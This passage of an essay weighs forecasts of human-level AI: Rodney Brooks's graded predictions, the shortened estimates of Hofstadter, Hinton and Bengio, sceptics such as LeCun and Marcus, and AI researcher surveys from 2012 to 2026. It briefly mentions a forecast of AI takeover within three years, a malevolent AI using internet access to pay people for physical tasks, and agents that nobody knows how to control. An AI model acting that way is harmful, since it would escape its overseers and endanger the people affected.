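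The best argument for the good mark is in the comments on the original post. There Brooks told Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, that its techniques were here to stay and that he only expected a new "poster child" to attract the hype. Language models became that poster child. The forecast was therefore right about when the next wave of excitement would come, but it did not cover what the new systems would be able to do.

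Brooks judged himself more harshly on the conversational agent. In January 2024 he thought ChatGPT had met half of the description, because it did not fall into recognisable patterns, but he said it remembered nothing beyond the current conversation. OpenAI has since let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations. In January 2026 Brooks still said that he had been too optimistic, and asked for an agent that talks as if it "understands the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations". In his 2018 entry he had asked for much less. This strict verdict counts against his record, but admitting to too much optimism suits a sceptic, because it implies that the technology is even further off than he said.

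In July 2026, Brooks settled seven of his predictions early, some of them by 18 months, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Six were no-earlier-than dates, which he marked correct. They included the care robot, the parcel robot and the forecast that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027. The seventh, that space-tourism flights would take place more than once a week by 2026, was a missed deadline. That left 19 predictions open, five of them labelled NIML.

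Judging a prediction before its date relies on another forecast instead of the outcome, though these early calls are probably right. Electric cars made up less than 8.5% of American car sales in 2025, and nobody had shown a robot that could reliably do even one of the care tasks.

### Driverless taxis

Brooks has been most clearly right about driverless cars, where his forecasts were more accurate than those of the people selling them. He collected 20 forecasts from 2017 in which executives said when such cars would arrive. By his count, 18 had fallen due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true. In April 2019 Elon Musk promised a million driverless Tesla taxis by the end of 2020. Brooks correctly predicted that there would be none.

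His own dates held up less well in the case of Waymo, Google's sister company. In 2018 he predicted that, before 2032, no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose where to get in and out. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He did not mark the forecast wrong, and in that year's scorecard he introduced a new category, "hemming and hawing", for cases where something seems to have happened early but falls short of what people had expected.

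He withheld the mark because people still help the cars. When a Waymo gets stuck, an employee can look at its camera images and tell it what to do. Brooks writes that this is believed to happen every few miles, though the companies don't publish the rate. The help mattered during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but they sent staff so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

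Brooks had already stated this condition in a note of January 2019, before Waymo started its service without drivers in Chandler, Arizona, so he did not invent it to rescue the forecast. The note said that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". An employee who advises a car is not quite operating it, however, so the rule did not clearly cover Waymo's arrangement.

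In July 2026 Brooks relaxed the condition for a different forecast, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He now counts services with remote help, as long as nobody sits in a front seat to take over. Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so he is very likely to be right even under the looser definition. If he applied that definition to the 2032 forecast, Waymo would have done in about six years what he thought would take at least fourteen, except that it does not always stop where the passenger asks.

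### What a no-earlier-than date can show

A no-earlier-than forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. Suppose that in 2018 one person expected a parcel robot in 2030 and another expected it in 2130, and both said "not before 2028". If the robot arrives in 2031, both forecasts count as correct, although the second person's expectation was off by about a century. Such a forecast can also be right without much foresight. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, a 2018 forecast that it won't happen before 2028 has about a 60% chance of being right.

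Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) shows how people can turn such a date into an expectation. It reported that Brooks said machines would be only as smart as a mouse by 2029. In his list, Brooks predicted only that no machine at the level of a mouse would exist before 2030, which would also be true if the first one arrived in 2500. In 2014 he had thought it would take luck to build even a lizard-level machine by 2044.

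These forecasts are most informative when well-placed people expect the event sooner. In 2018, some readers took offence at Brooks's date for electric cars, which they thought far too pessimistic. He now fairly describes the forecast as correct and "probably wildly optimistic".

Brooks knows about this weakness. In 2022 he said he might use a separate colour for no-earlier-than dates that had passed years before without the predicted event happening, and he recoloured one about motorway lanes reserved for driverless cars. He also asked whether he deserved credit for predicting that such lanes would not appear soon, given that nobody was working on them.

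Entries with deadlines are a better test, because they can fail in either direction. SpaceX put people into orbit in 2020, within the window Brooks had set for the next crewed launch on an American rocket. Boeing became the second company to do so in 2024, after his 2022 deadline. His deadline for frequent space-tourism flights has also passed unmet, and he thinks his 2031 deadline for a city to clear an area for driverless cars is in grave danger. When he has been wrong, he has usually expected things too soon, which is evidence that he is not simply pessimistic about new technology.

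Brooks grades his own predictions. He wondered whether he could be unbiased after 45 years in the field, and answered "Probably not". He left the original post online, so others can check his grading. The original gives 2022 as the earliest year for a first, restricted driverless taxi service, but his later tables give 2021. This small slip doesn't affect the mark.

In 2025 he added five forecasts about the decade to 2036, none of them about AGI, and listed them in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. They describe what will happen in that period, so they can be wrong in more ways than a no-earlier-than date. One is that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands".

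### From robots to reasoning

Brooks's 2018 predictions were a good guide to the state of household robots in 2026. He knows what real homes are like, and says that one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into them. In January 2026 he reported that no laboratory had shown a home robot that could get through a cluttered house and manage even a single step. Suction grippers had improved a lot, but hands with fingers had progressed very slowly. Makers of humanoid robots were promising machines that could soon do most of what a person does, but at live demonstrations people remotely controlled the robots that handled objects.

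That record is much weaker evidence about when machines will reason as well as people. Brooks commented on the home robot that "What is easy for humans is still very, very hard for robots". Tasks that are hard for humans are also often easy for machines, so a machine that can't cross a doorstep may still write a good program. Failure with stairs and door handles counts against AGI only if the definition of AGI includes manual work.

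The same goes for Brooks's view of danger. In 2014 he said a malevolent AI would need dexterous hands "and/or other tools". A program with internet access already has other tools, and it can pay people to do physical tasks.

In 2019 Brooks linked self-driving cars to AGI more directly. He argued that a machine with all human abilities could drive, so AGI can't arrive before self-driving cars do. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected such cars to join the roads over the next 30 to 50 years, and Brooks concluded that AGI must take at least that long and probably much longer. But a commenter quoted other interviews in which Urmson expected small-scale services within five years, followed by decades of expansion. Brooks replied that Urmson's 30 to 50 years was for cars that could drive anywhere without help. In the fuller quotation, the figure looks more like an estimate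 of how long the cars would take to spread. AGI might also be what finally solves driving. The two would then arrive together, and we couldn't predict the date from experience with purpose-built cars.

Brooks has since warned, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026), against confusing the speeds of research, hype, deployment and economic change. He says a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid demonstration, software typically takes twenty or more to spread, and a technology takes over fifty to reshape the economy. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks called this the mistake of thinking that "this time is different".

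Brooks may be right about the economy. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months, but trying a free program is much easier than rebuilding a business around it. However, the slow stages of adoption come after AGI arrives. A system would be AGI as soon as it had the required abilities, even if only its developers were using it and most firms took another thirty years to adopt it.

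Few of Brooks's predictions concern mental ability, and the undated one that does has held up badly, because one language model does too many different jobs to count as a point solution. Brooks objects that such a model produces something that sounds like an answer, whether or not it is true. When he first used ChatGPT, to adapt some software to a new Apple chip, it gave him detailed instructions for calling functions that did not exist. By January 2026 he was praising "real progress" in coding assistants, though he called programming a narrow field. Coding assistants have improved much faster than robot hands, and in 2018 he said the hands in wide use had not improved for 40 years.

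In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) had already warned against judging a machine's general ability from one impressive performance. The warning also applies to a poor performance, such as a robot's failure to fold laundry.

The entries still open may not settle the matter either. In 2024 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 had solved 75% of a set of puzzles about people's false beliefs, about as many as six-year-olds had in earlier studies. Other researchers had found that small changes to such puzzles could make an earlier model fail. Brooks could also reply that his forecast was about a robot with a "real idea" of people, and he has not said what test would show that a robot has one. The mouse entry is the first of the animal comparisons to fall due, in 2030. In 2018 he wrote that he would need a new blog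 post to explain what he meant by it, and that comment was still there in January 2026.

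## Hofstadter, Hinton and Bengio: three researchers who gave up long estimates

While Brooks moved his median from 2200 to 2300, three researchers of similar standing, Douglas Hofstadter, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, shortened their estimates. In 2023 each said that machines might match or surpass people within about five to twenty years, after long believing this was many decades or even centuries off. Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist at Indiana University whose 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* drew many people into AI. Hinton and Bengio helped to invent deep learning. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun, who was not persuaded by the same evidence.

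### Hofstadter's doubts before 2023

Hofstadter always thought a machine could have a mind, since a brain is a physical object, but he thought it would take hundreds of years for one to come anywhere near a human mind. He had learned about computers around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program, and making such rigid systems behave fluidly seemed "infinitely far away".

In his 1979 book, Hofstadter predicted that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it was generally intelligent. A friend who was a psychologist and chess champion had convinced him that masters win by recognising patterns, which the programs of the time could not do. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mostly by searching through enormous numbers of moves, and it could do nothing except play chess.

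Computer-composed music upset Hofstadter more. The composer David Cope had written a program, EMI, that produced pieces in the style of Chopin. When Hofstadter had a pianist play one of them and a little-known work by Chopin at the Eastman School of Music, many of the teachers thought the program's piece was the real Chopin.

In May 2014, Hofstadter told about 20 engineers at a Google meeting that he was "terrified". Melanie Mitchell, his former doctoral student and one of the experts in Hanson's survey, went with him and described the meeting in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. Hofstadter mainly feared that creativity would turn out to be easy to mechanise, a mere "bag of tricks". He still strongly doubted that Kurzweil's singularity would happen, but worried that Kurzweil might be right about everything except the dates. The engineers were baffled. Several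 expected human-level AI within 30 years and saw nothing frightening in it.

In public, Hofstadter sounded much surer of himself. In June 2022 he wrote in The Economist that GPT-3 had given him a record time for walking across the English Channel, and he called its answers "cluelessly clueless". A year later, in a podcast interview, he said that AI might very soon be far more intelligent than people. Asked what he meant by soon, he said that part of him thought 5 years, part thought 20, and part had no idea. He was describing his shock and gave no probabilities, so people who quote this as "5 to 20 years" make it more precise than it was.

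He gave many reasons, including chess, Go, translation, poetry and sensible answers to difficult questions. The design of language models also surprised him. Signals pass through these networks in only one direction, whereas the brain is full of loops, and he had never imagined that deep thinking could come from a one-way network. (A language model does loop in another way, because it adds each new word to the text and processes the whole text again before choosing the next, so it can build on its earlier steps.) Like Allen and Greaves, he had expected real AI to need an organisation about as complicated as the mind's.

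### Hinton's moving range

Hinton has given more dates than the other two. In November 2015 Raffi Khatchadourian reported in The New Yorker that Hinton had told Bostrom he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070". Hinton remembered a slightly shorter estimate when he left Google in May 2023, saying he had thought it was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. Weeks earlier, he had told CBS News that his old figure was 20 to 50 years, Futurism reported.

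| Date | Hinton's estimate for AI that matches or surpasses people | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | No sooner than 2070 | 2070 or later |
| March 2023 | 20 years or less | By 2043 |
| May 2023 | 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |
| February 2024 | 50% chance within 20 years | Even odds by 2044 |
| August 2025 | 5 to 20 years | 2030 to 2045 |
| November 2026 | 3 to 10 years | 2029 to 2036 |

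For the later rows, Technology Times reprints the May 2023 interview, and Analytics India Magazine quotes the 2024 statement, from a lecture at Oxford. CNN's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent* (2025) gives the August 2025 range, and a report in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) gives the latest one.

The early end of his range has barely moved since 2023. The late end stayed in the mid-2040s until 2025 and has since moved about nine years earlier. The 2024 statement is more cautious than it looks, because it leaves a 50% chance that AI will take longer than 20 years. In May 2023 he would not rule out AI arriving in a year or two, or taking 100 years.

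Hinton changed his mind partly because of what he saw language models do. In Valence's *AI unpacked with Geoffrey Hinton*, he says that in 2010 even people who believed in neural networks would not have expected anything like GPT-4 within 14 years. He told the New York Times to compare AI with what it had been five years earlier and project the difference forward. This projection only gives the right date if progress continues at a similar pace.

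Hinton's other reason was that he had changed his mind about how artificial networks compare with the brain. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* recounts that for years he had thought they were inferior. By 2023 he suspected they were better in some ways. Developers can run many identical copies of a model on different data and then combine what they have learned, which people can't do with brains. He also told MIT Technology Review that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person, although language models had at most about a trillion connections and the brain has 100 trillion. He thought that perhaps the models had a better way of learning.

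Ng had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion in 2015, arguing that machines needed new algorithms because they required so much more text than people do. Both observations are correct. Hinton's comparison suggests that researchers may not have to copy the brain more closely, which removes one reason to expect a long delay, but it does not show how long the remaining work will take.

Hinton has since made more specific forecasts about mathematics. In June 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* that Hinton expected AI to overtake the best mathematicians within ten years and perhaps to reach Einstein's level within twenty. He argued that a program can invent its own mathematical conjectures, test them and learn from the failures. A language model could similarly look for contradictions among its own beliefs and learn by resolving them,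 without much new data. This could plausibly improve its reasoning, although beliefs can be consistent and still be false.

Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed. At the same event Paul Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Hinton had until recently expected such dangers in about ten years, and began to consider an earlier date after learning of Christiano's forecasts. If so, he based his latest revision partly on another person's judgement.

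Hinton has also expected progress too soon. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train them. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, an opinion piece on a conservative website, Bolt (2026) uses Hinton's admission of this error to argue against alarm about AI. The mistake is a good reason to distrust Hinton's dates, but it doesn't show whether they are too early or too late. Within about a year, he predicted one job's automation too early and put AGI at a date he now considers far too late.

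Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, went further in October 2026 and said that all of Hinton's predictions had failed. Hinton replied that he was describing a serious risk, not predicting a particular event, according to the Bengali-language newspaper Ajker Patrika (2026). Nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, he said. Huang's claim is too sweeping, because the range Hinton gave in 2023 doesn't begin until 2028. Hinton himself has told people not to trust him very far. In a public conversation with Senator Bernie Sanders in November 2025, he compared forecasting AI to driving in fog and said that people could see clearly for a year or two but had "no idea" about ten years out, according to Fortune (2025).

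### Bengio and the missing ability to reason

Of the three, Bengio explains his change of mind in the most detail, in his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had thought human-level AI was plausible but "decades to centuries away". When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he immediately looked for its failures. He found incoherent answers and concluded that AI was still far from deliberate, step-by-step reasoning, which he had spent years trying to add to neural networks.

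Within a month or two, Bengio was more impressed by what ChatGPT got right than by what it got wrong. It had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, and he thought its developers had probably changed nothing fundamental and just used more computation and more or better data. This counted against his own papers, which had argued that something was missing, and he had been working for over two years on a training method that he hoped would supply it. His new estimate for human-level AI was 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

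Bengio's claim was much stronger than Hinton's, although people often report the two together. If Bengio divided the remaining 10% equally between earlier and later dates, he was 95% sure of human-level AI by 2043, while Hinton in 2024 gave it an even chance by 2044. Bengio's estimate also depended partly on his hopes for his own method, and researchers are seldom the best judges of their own methods' prospects. But he was right that reasoning would soon improve. From late 2024, companies trained models to work through a problem in writing before answering, and these models did much better at mathematics and programming.

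By 2026 he was describing a wider range of possibilities. In a January video interview, Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026), he said AI might perform most human tasks within five years, or might progress more slowly if it met limits nobody had seen yet. That September he and Hinton joined scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in a paper warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. Stan reported in *The window for action may close* (2026) that they urged governments to act.

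### What they ignored while AGI seemed distant

Hofstadter said in 2023 that the goal had seemed so far away that he "wasn't worried about it". Bengio said much the same. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them, and he assumed that society would benefit greatly from AI long before any serious danger. He also imagined that anything so distant would work quite differently from existing systems, so nobody could design safety measures for it yet. His belief that safety work was premature came from his forecast, whereas Littman's airbag argument for a similar view does not depend on a date.

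Bengio read a draft of Russell's 2019 book on controlling superhuman AI and understood the arguments, but he thought the problem belonged to the distant future and went on with his research. After he changed his estimate, he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and began to read more about safety. He found that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. This had also been true in 2019, but he had not felt any need to find out then. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design safer AI.

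This is unusually direct evidence that a long forecast can lead a capable researcher to neglect a problem, but it relies on one man's memory of his own motives. He also offers another explanation, writing that it is painful to think one's life's work might be destructive and that people take comfort in reassuring arguments. He may have neglected the danger because he thought it was distant, or he may have found it easy to believe it was distant because he did not want to think about it.

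Hinton, by contrast, might have carried on in 2015 even if he had expected human-level AI sooner, since he was already working on AI despite expecting harm. In the conversation that year, he told Bostrom that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he continued his research, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

### How much a change of mind proves

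These reversals are better evidence that the old estimates were overconfident than that the new ones are right. Bengio published no figure before ChatGPT for the chance of human-level AI within twenty years, but suppose he had put it at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. To justify raising it to 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, the evidence of those few months would have to be about 930 times more likely if human-level AI was near than if it was not. If he had started at 20%, it would still have to be 76 times more likely.

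It is easy to imagine a world in which language models improve quickly for several years and then stall for thirty. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were impressive, but they can hardly have been 930 times less likely in that world than in one without the stall. So someone who changed their estimate that much was probably too confident before the change, after it, or both.

The three changes of mind also don't count as three separate pieces of evidence, because all three men were reacting to the same few systems, and Bengio's essay cites a talk by Hinton. They have some value as testimony, since each man was admitting something unwelcome about work he had cared about for decades. That makes it likely that they were sincere, but their estimates could still be wrong.

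Publicity makes these changes of mind seem more common than they are. Newspapers around the world reported that a "godfather of AI" had left Google and regretted his life's work, but researchers whose views stay the same do not make headlines. Some people have also moved toward longer estimates, as Hanson did after his early excitement in 1983. Surveys are better evidence of how opinion has changed because they also include people who kept their views.

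### Those who were not persuaded

LeCun is the most important exception, because he knows the technology as well as Hinton and Bengio do. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported his view that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company building systems that learn to predict events from video and other sensory data.

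One of LeCun's examples failed quickly. In January 2022 he said that no model trained on text, however large, would learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year chatbots were answering such questions correctly. His broader argument still holds, because a system can describe how objects move and still be unable to handle them, as Brooks's robots show. But that argument is about method, so human-level AI could arrive quite soon if LeCun's own approach worked, even if he was right about language models. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more.

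Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks will remain unreliable unless researchers combine them with explicit rules and symbols. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall". Models have since improved enormously, but they still make the confident mistakes he emphasised. In September 2026 the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that he disputed claims that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI.

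Marcus also objected to Hinton's statement that companies were creating new "beings". He called language models "interactive fiction" that imitates the words of real beings. Lichtenberg wrote that if Marcus is right about this, much of the urgency disappears, but a machine can be capable or dangerous without an inner life or the sentience that Ng had in mind.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, because AI agents still lacked several abilities, such as learning continually from their work. That would mean about 2035, near the middle of the range Bengio gave when he said publicly that he was alarmed. People in the industry nevertheless considered Karpathy's forecast pessimistic.

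Mitchell has stayed closer to her old position. At the time of the 2014 Google meeting, she thought human-level AI was more than a century away. She has since found the behaviour of language models amazing, at least some of the time, but still thinks the problem is much harder than many of her colleagues suppose. She dislikes being called an AI sceptic because she works on AI herself.

### When twenty years became a long time

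Karpathy sounded pessimistic because expectations had changed so much. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, described the change in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025). Before ChatGPT, she wrote, people with "short" timelines thought that extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, while people with "long" ones saw no evidence that it would come within about 30. To show how bold the shorter view once seemed, she cited an 8,500-word essay from 2016 that argued the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was more than 10%.

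Forethought's *Broad Timelines* illustrates the newer usage. It gives Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as a good example of someone with a long timeline. His median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. That was 20 years away, and remote work includes only what people can do through a computer, so his date for AGI in the fullest sense could be later. At the short end, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI with the abilities of a "country of geniuses" would almost certainly exist by 2030.

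A person who calls their timeline long today may expect AGI sooner than someone who called theirs short in 2015. A sceptic who now says "not for twenty years" is making a much weaker claim than Ng did when he spoke of hundreds or thousands of years. Ng now says decades. Of the sceptics who have given dates, only a few, such as Brooks and Hanson, still expect AGI to take a century or more.

The new usage is far from universal. In *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that timelines had become short only among the people Toner knew in technology circles. The reader wrote that two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. The physicists laughed, and one answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader thought that the physicists might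 not know how good AI had become, but that people in technology might equally be underestimating how hard physics is.

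## Surveys of AI researchers from 2012 to 2026

Toner's contacts in technology and a roomful of physicists are both poor samples of expert opinion. Several groups have surveyed AI researchers more systematically since 2012, which gives a better test of whether "centuries" was ever the field's usual answer. The date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better than people was never more than about 45 years away. Their 50% date for machines that could take over every occupation was a century away in 2016 and even further away in 2022.

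In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller, a philosopher, and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to people who had attended either of two AI conferences, to members of a Greek AI society, and to the hundred most cited authors in the field. They asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. About four in ten replies came from people who had attended the conference that was specifically about AGI, so the sample leaned towards enthusiasts. But the most cited authors gave a 50% chance by 2050, only ten years later than the whole sample.

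AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys since then. Katja Grace, who leads the project, asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences about two events. One was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was answered in December 2024 and published in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the survey's main dates.

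The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026.

| Survey | People invited | Replies | Question | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Two conferences, a Greek society, 100 most cited authors | 170 (31%) | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
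| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 (21%) | HLMI | 2061 |
| | | | Full automation of labour | 2138 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Authors at two conferences | 738 (17%) | HLMI | 2060 |
| | | | Full automation of labour | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six conferences and journals | 2,778 (15%) | HLMI | 2047 |
| | | | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Authors at six conferences and journals | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 analysed | HLMI | 2042 |
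| | | | Full automation of labour | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Standing panel | Not applicable | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

(Some reports give 2059 instead of 2060 for HLMI in the 2022 survey.)

Most AI researchers would therefore have rejected "centuries" as a forecast for HLMI, even in 2016. Etzioni's poll that year can't show whether respondents expected it to take centuries, because the latest date option was "more than 25 years". The answers to Hanson's poll did imply centuries, but he had asked about past progress.

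A sceptic could find better support in the answers about jobs. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median researcher in the 2016 survey gave full automation of labour a 10% chance within 50 years, 50% within 100 and 90% within 200. Someone who said in 2016 that machines would not be able to do every job for a century was giving a typical answer.

That median answer of 100 years became 122 in the paper's headline forecast because of how AI Impacts combines the replies. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then merge the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. AI Impacts averages the curves and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%.

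Averaging also gives the respondents who expect automation soonest a lot of influence over the early years of the forecast. If nine researchers gave full automation a 1% chance within 20 years and a tenth gave it 91%, the average would be 10%. Something like this happened in 2016, when the averaged forecast reached 10% after 20 years but the median researcher's forecast took 50 years to reach 10%.

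In the surveys, ordinary researchers also shifted their forecasts when Hinton and Bengio changed their minds, but by much less than Bengio did. Their HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. It had moved by one year in the previous six. Even after the shift, the researchers' 50% date was 24 years away, later than Bengio's entire range of 5 to 20 years.

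### Two questions, 69 years apart

In 2023 the researchers put high-level machine intelligence at 2047 and full automation of labour at 2116. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, participants were randomly assigned to answer one question or the other. The two groups should therefore have held much the same views, and differences between them can't plausibly explain the 69-year gap.

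The dates are also in the wrong order. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks in every job, so full automation should be possible by the time HLMI arrives, if not before. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) made much the same point in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They granted that people might dispute how tasks relate to occupations, and said they did not know what caused the gap. They also pointed out two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People in the other group estimated when machines could take over several particular occupations before answering the question about all occupations.

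The instruction about disruption can explain only a small part of the gap. The average 2023 answers on full automation gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, which closely matches a steady chance of 0.75% a year. At that rate, the chance by 2047 is about 17%, whereas the answers on HLMI gave 50%. For disruption to explain the difference, researchers would have to be extremely pessimistic, expecting wars or other disasters to delay science in about two-thirds of the cases in which it would otherwise have succeeded by 2047.

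Some respondents may have been thinking about how long employers would take to replace people. Brooks allows more than fifty years for a technology to reshape the economy, so such a delay could be long enough to explain the gap between the dates for HLMI and full automation. The survey told both groups to consider only whether automation was feasible, but some respondents may not have followed the instruction. If this were the main cause, the gap should have stayed about the same from survey to survey, but it was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Between the first two surveys, the date for full automation moved 26 years later while the date for HLMI hardly changed. It is difficult to think of any AI news from that period that should have had that effect.

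The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Someone who has just estimated when a machine could replace a surgeon has had to think about frightened patients and unexpected bleeding, which the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind. Hanson distrusts direct forecasts of AGI for a similar reason. On that view, 2116 is the more considered answer. But thinking about specific jobs may also mislead people by fixing their attention on whichever one looks hardest to automate. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical from survey to survey so that it can compare the answers, so its surveys can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of the wording. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the 2024 survey still consider the size of the gap unexplained.

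The gap is a minimum estimate of how unreliable the answers are, since two randomly chosen groups from the same population gave dates 69 years apart for nearly the same event. Citing only 2047 makes researchers sound much surer of an early date than they are, while citing only 2116 can make AGI seem too distant to affect anyone alive today. Adamczewski has also pooled the answers to both questions, which at least avoids choosing whichever one suits an argument. Averaging the two forecasts puts the 50% date around 2070, but the average is no more reliable than the answers behind it.

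The two groups differed less on the date by which they saw a 10% chance. In 2023, that date was 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation. People who quote 2116 as reassurance seldom mention that the more sceptical wording also produced a 10% chance within 14 years.

Both questions also set a stricter standard than AGI does. A machine could match people at every cognitive task and still be unable to lay bricks, or cost more than human workers. Researchers who answered consistently would therefore give earlier dates for AGI than for HLMI.

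### What the 2026 panel forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI excludes manual work but is otherwise strict. A commercially available system must outperform a professional who is better than 90% of colleagues in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as paying people for the same work. A system that wrote better software than nearly every programmer but handled tax law only as well as an average tax lawyer would not count as AGI.

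The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. People often quote 2050 without the condition, which makes the experts' forecast sound earlier than it was. Without the condition, the chance by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, and someone who held exactly these views would reach an even chance in about 2057.

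The Institute's date is eight years later than the 2042 that AI researchers gave for HLMI, even though HLMI should be harder to reach because it includes physical work. The difference may be partly because the panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as people who build AI. The experts were also predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI had arrived, so if it arrives in 2040 but most of them don't accept this until 2045, the correct answer is 2045.

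The Institute has had trouble with this kind of wording before. In 2025 it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, including prize-worthy novels by AI and new cures for cancer. The panel had instead estimated what share of its own members would say in 2030 that rapid progress best described events. That share is not a probability of rapid progress, since someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" is also certain that most of it would not. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to this and noted that the wording of a question had changed people's answers in an earlier survey by the Institute. The Institute then corrected its report, as a comment under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* acknowledges. The 2026 question about AGI asks for a probability,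 so it avoids the worst of the problem.

A looser definition gives very different answers. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research, and defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, another 43.7% expected it within five years, and only 3.9% thought nobody could build it. Yet 52.4% said it would take a fundamental discovery, so at least 18% must have thought both that a discovery was necessary and that AGI was already here or at most five years away. The sample is too small to compare with the AI Impacts surveys, but the result suggests that experts whose forecasts differ by decades may partly be disagreeing about what counts as AGI.

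### Milestones that have come due

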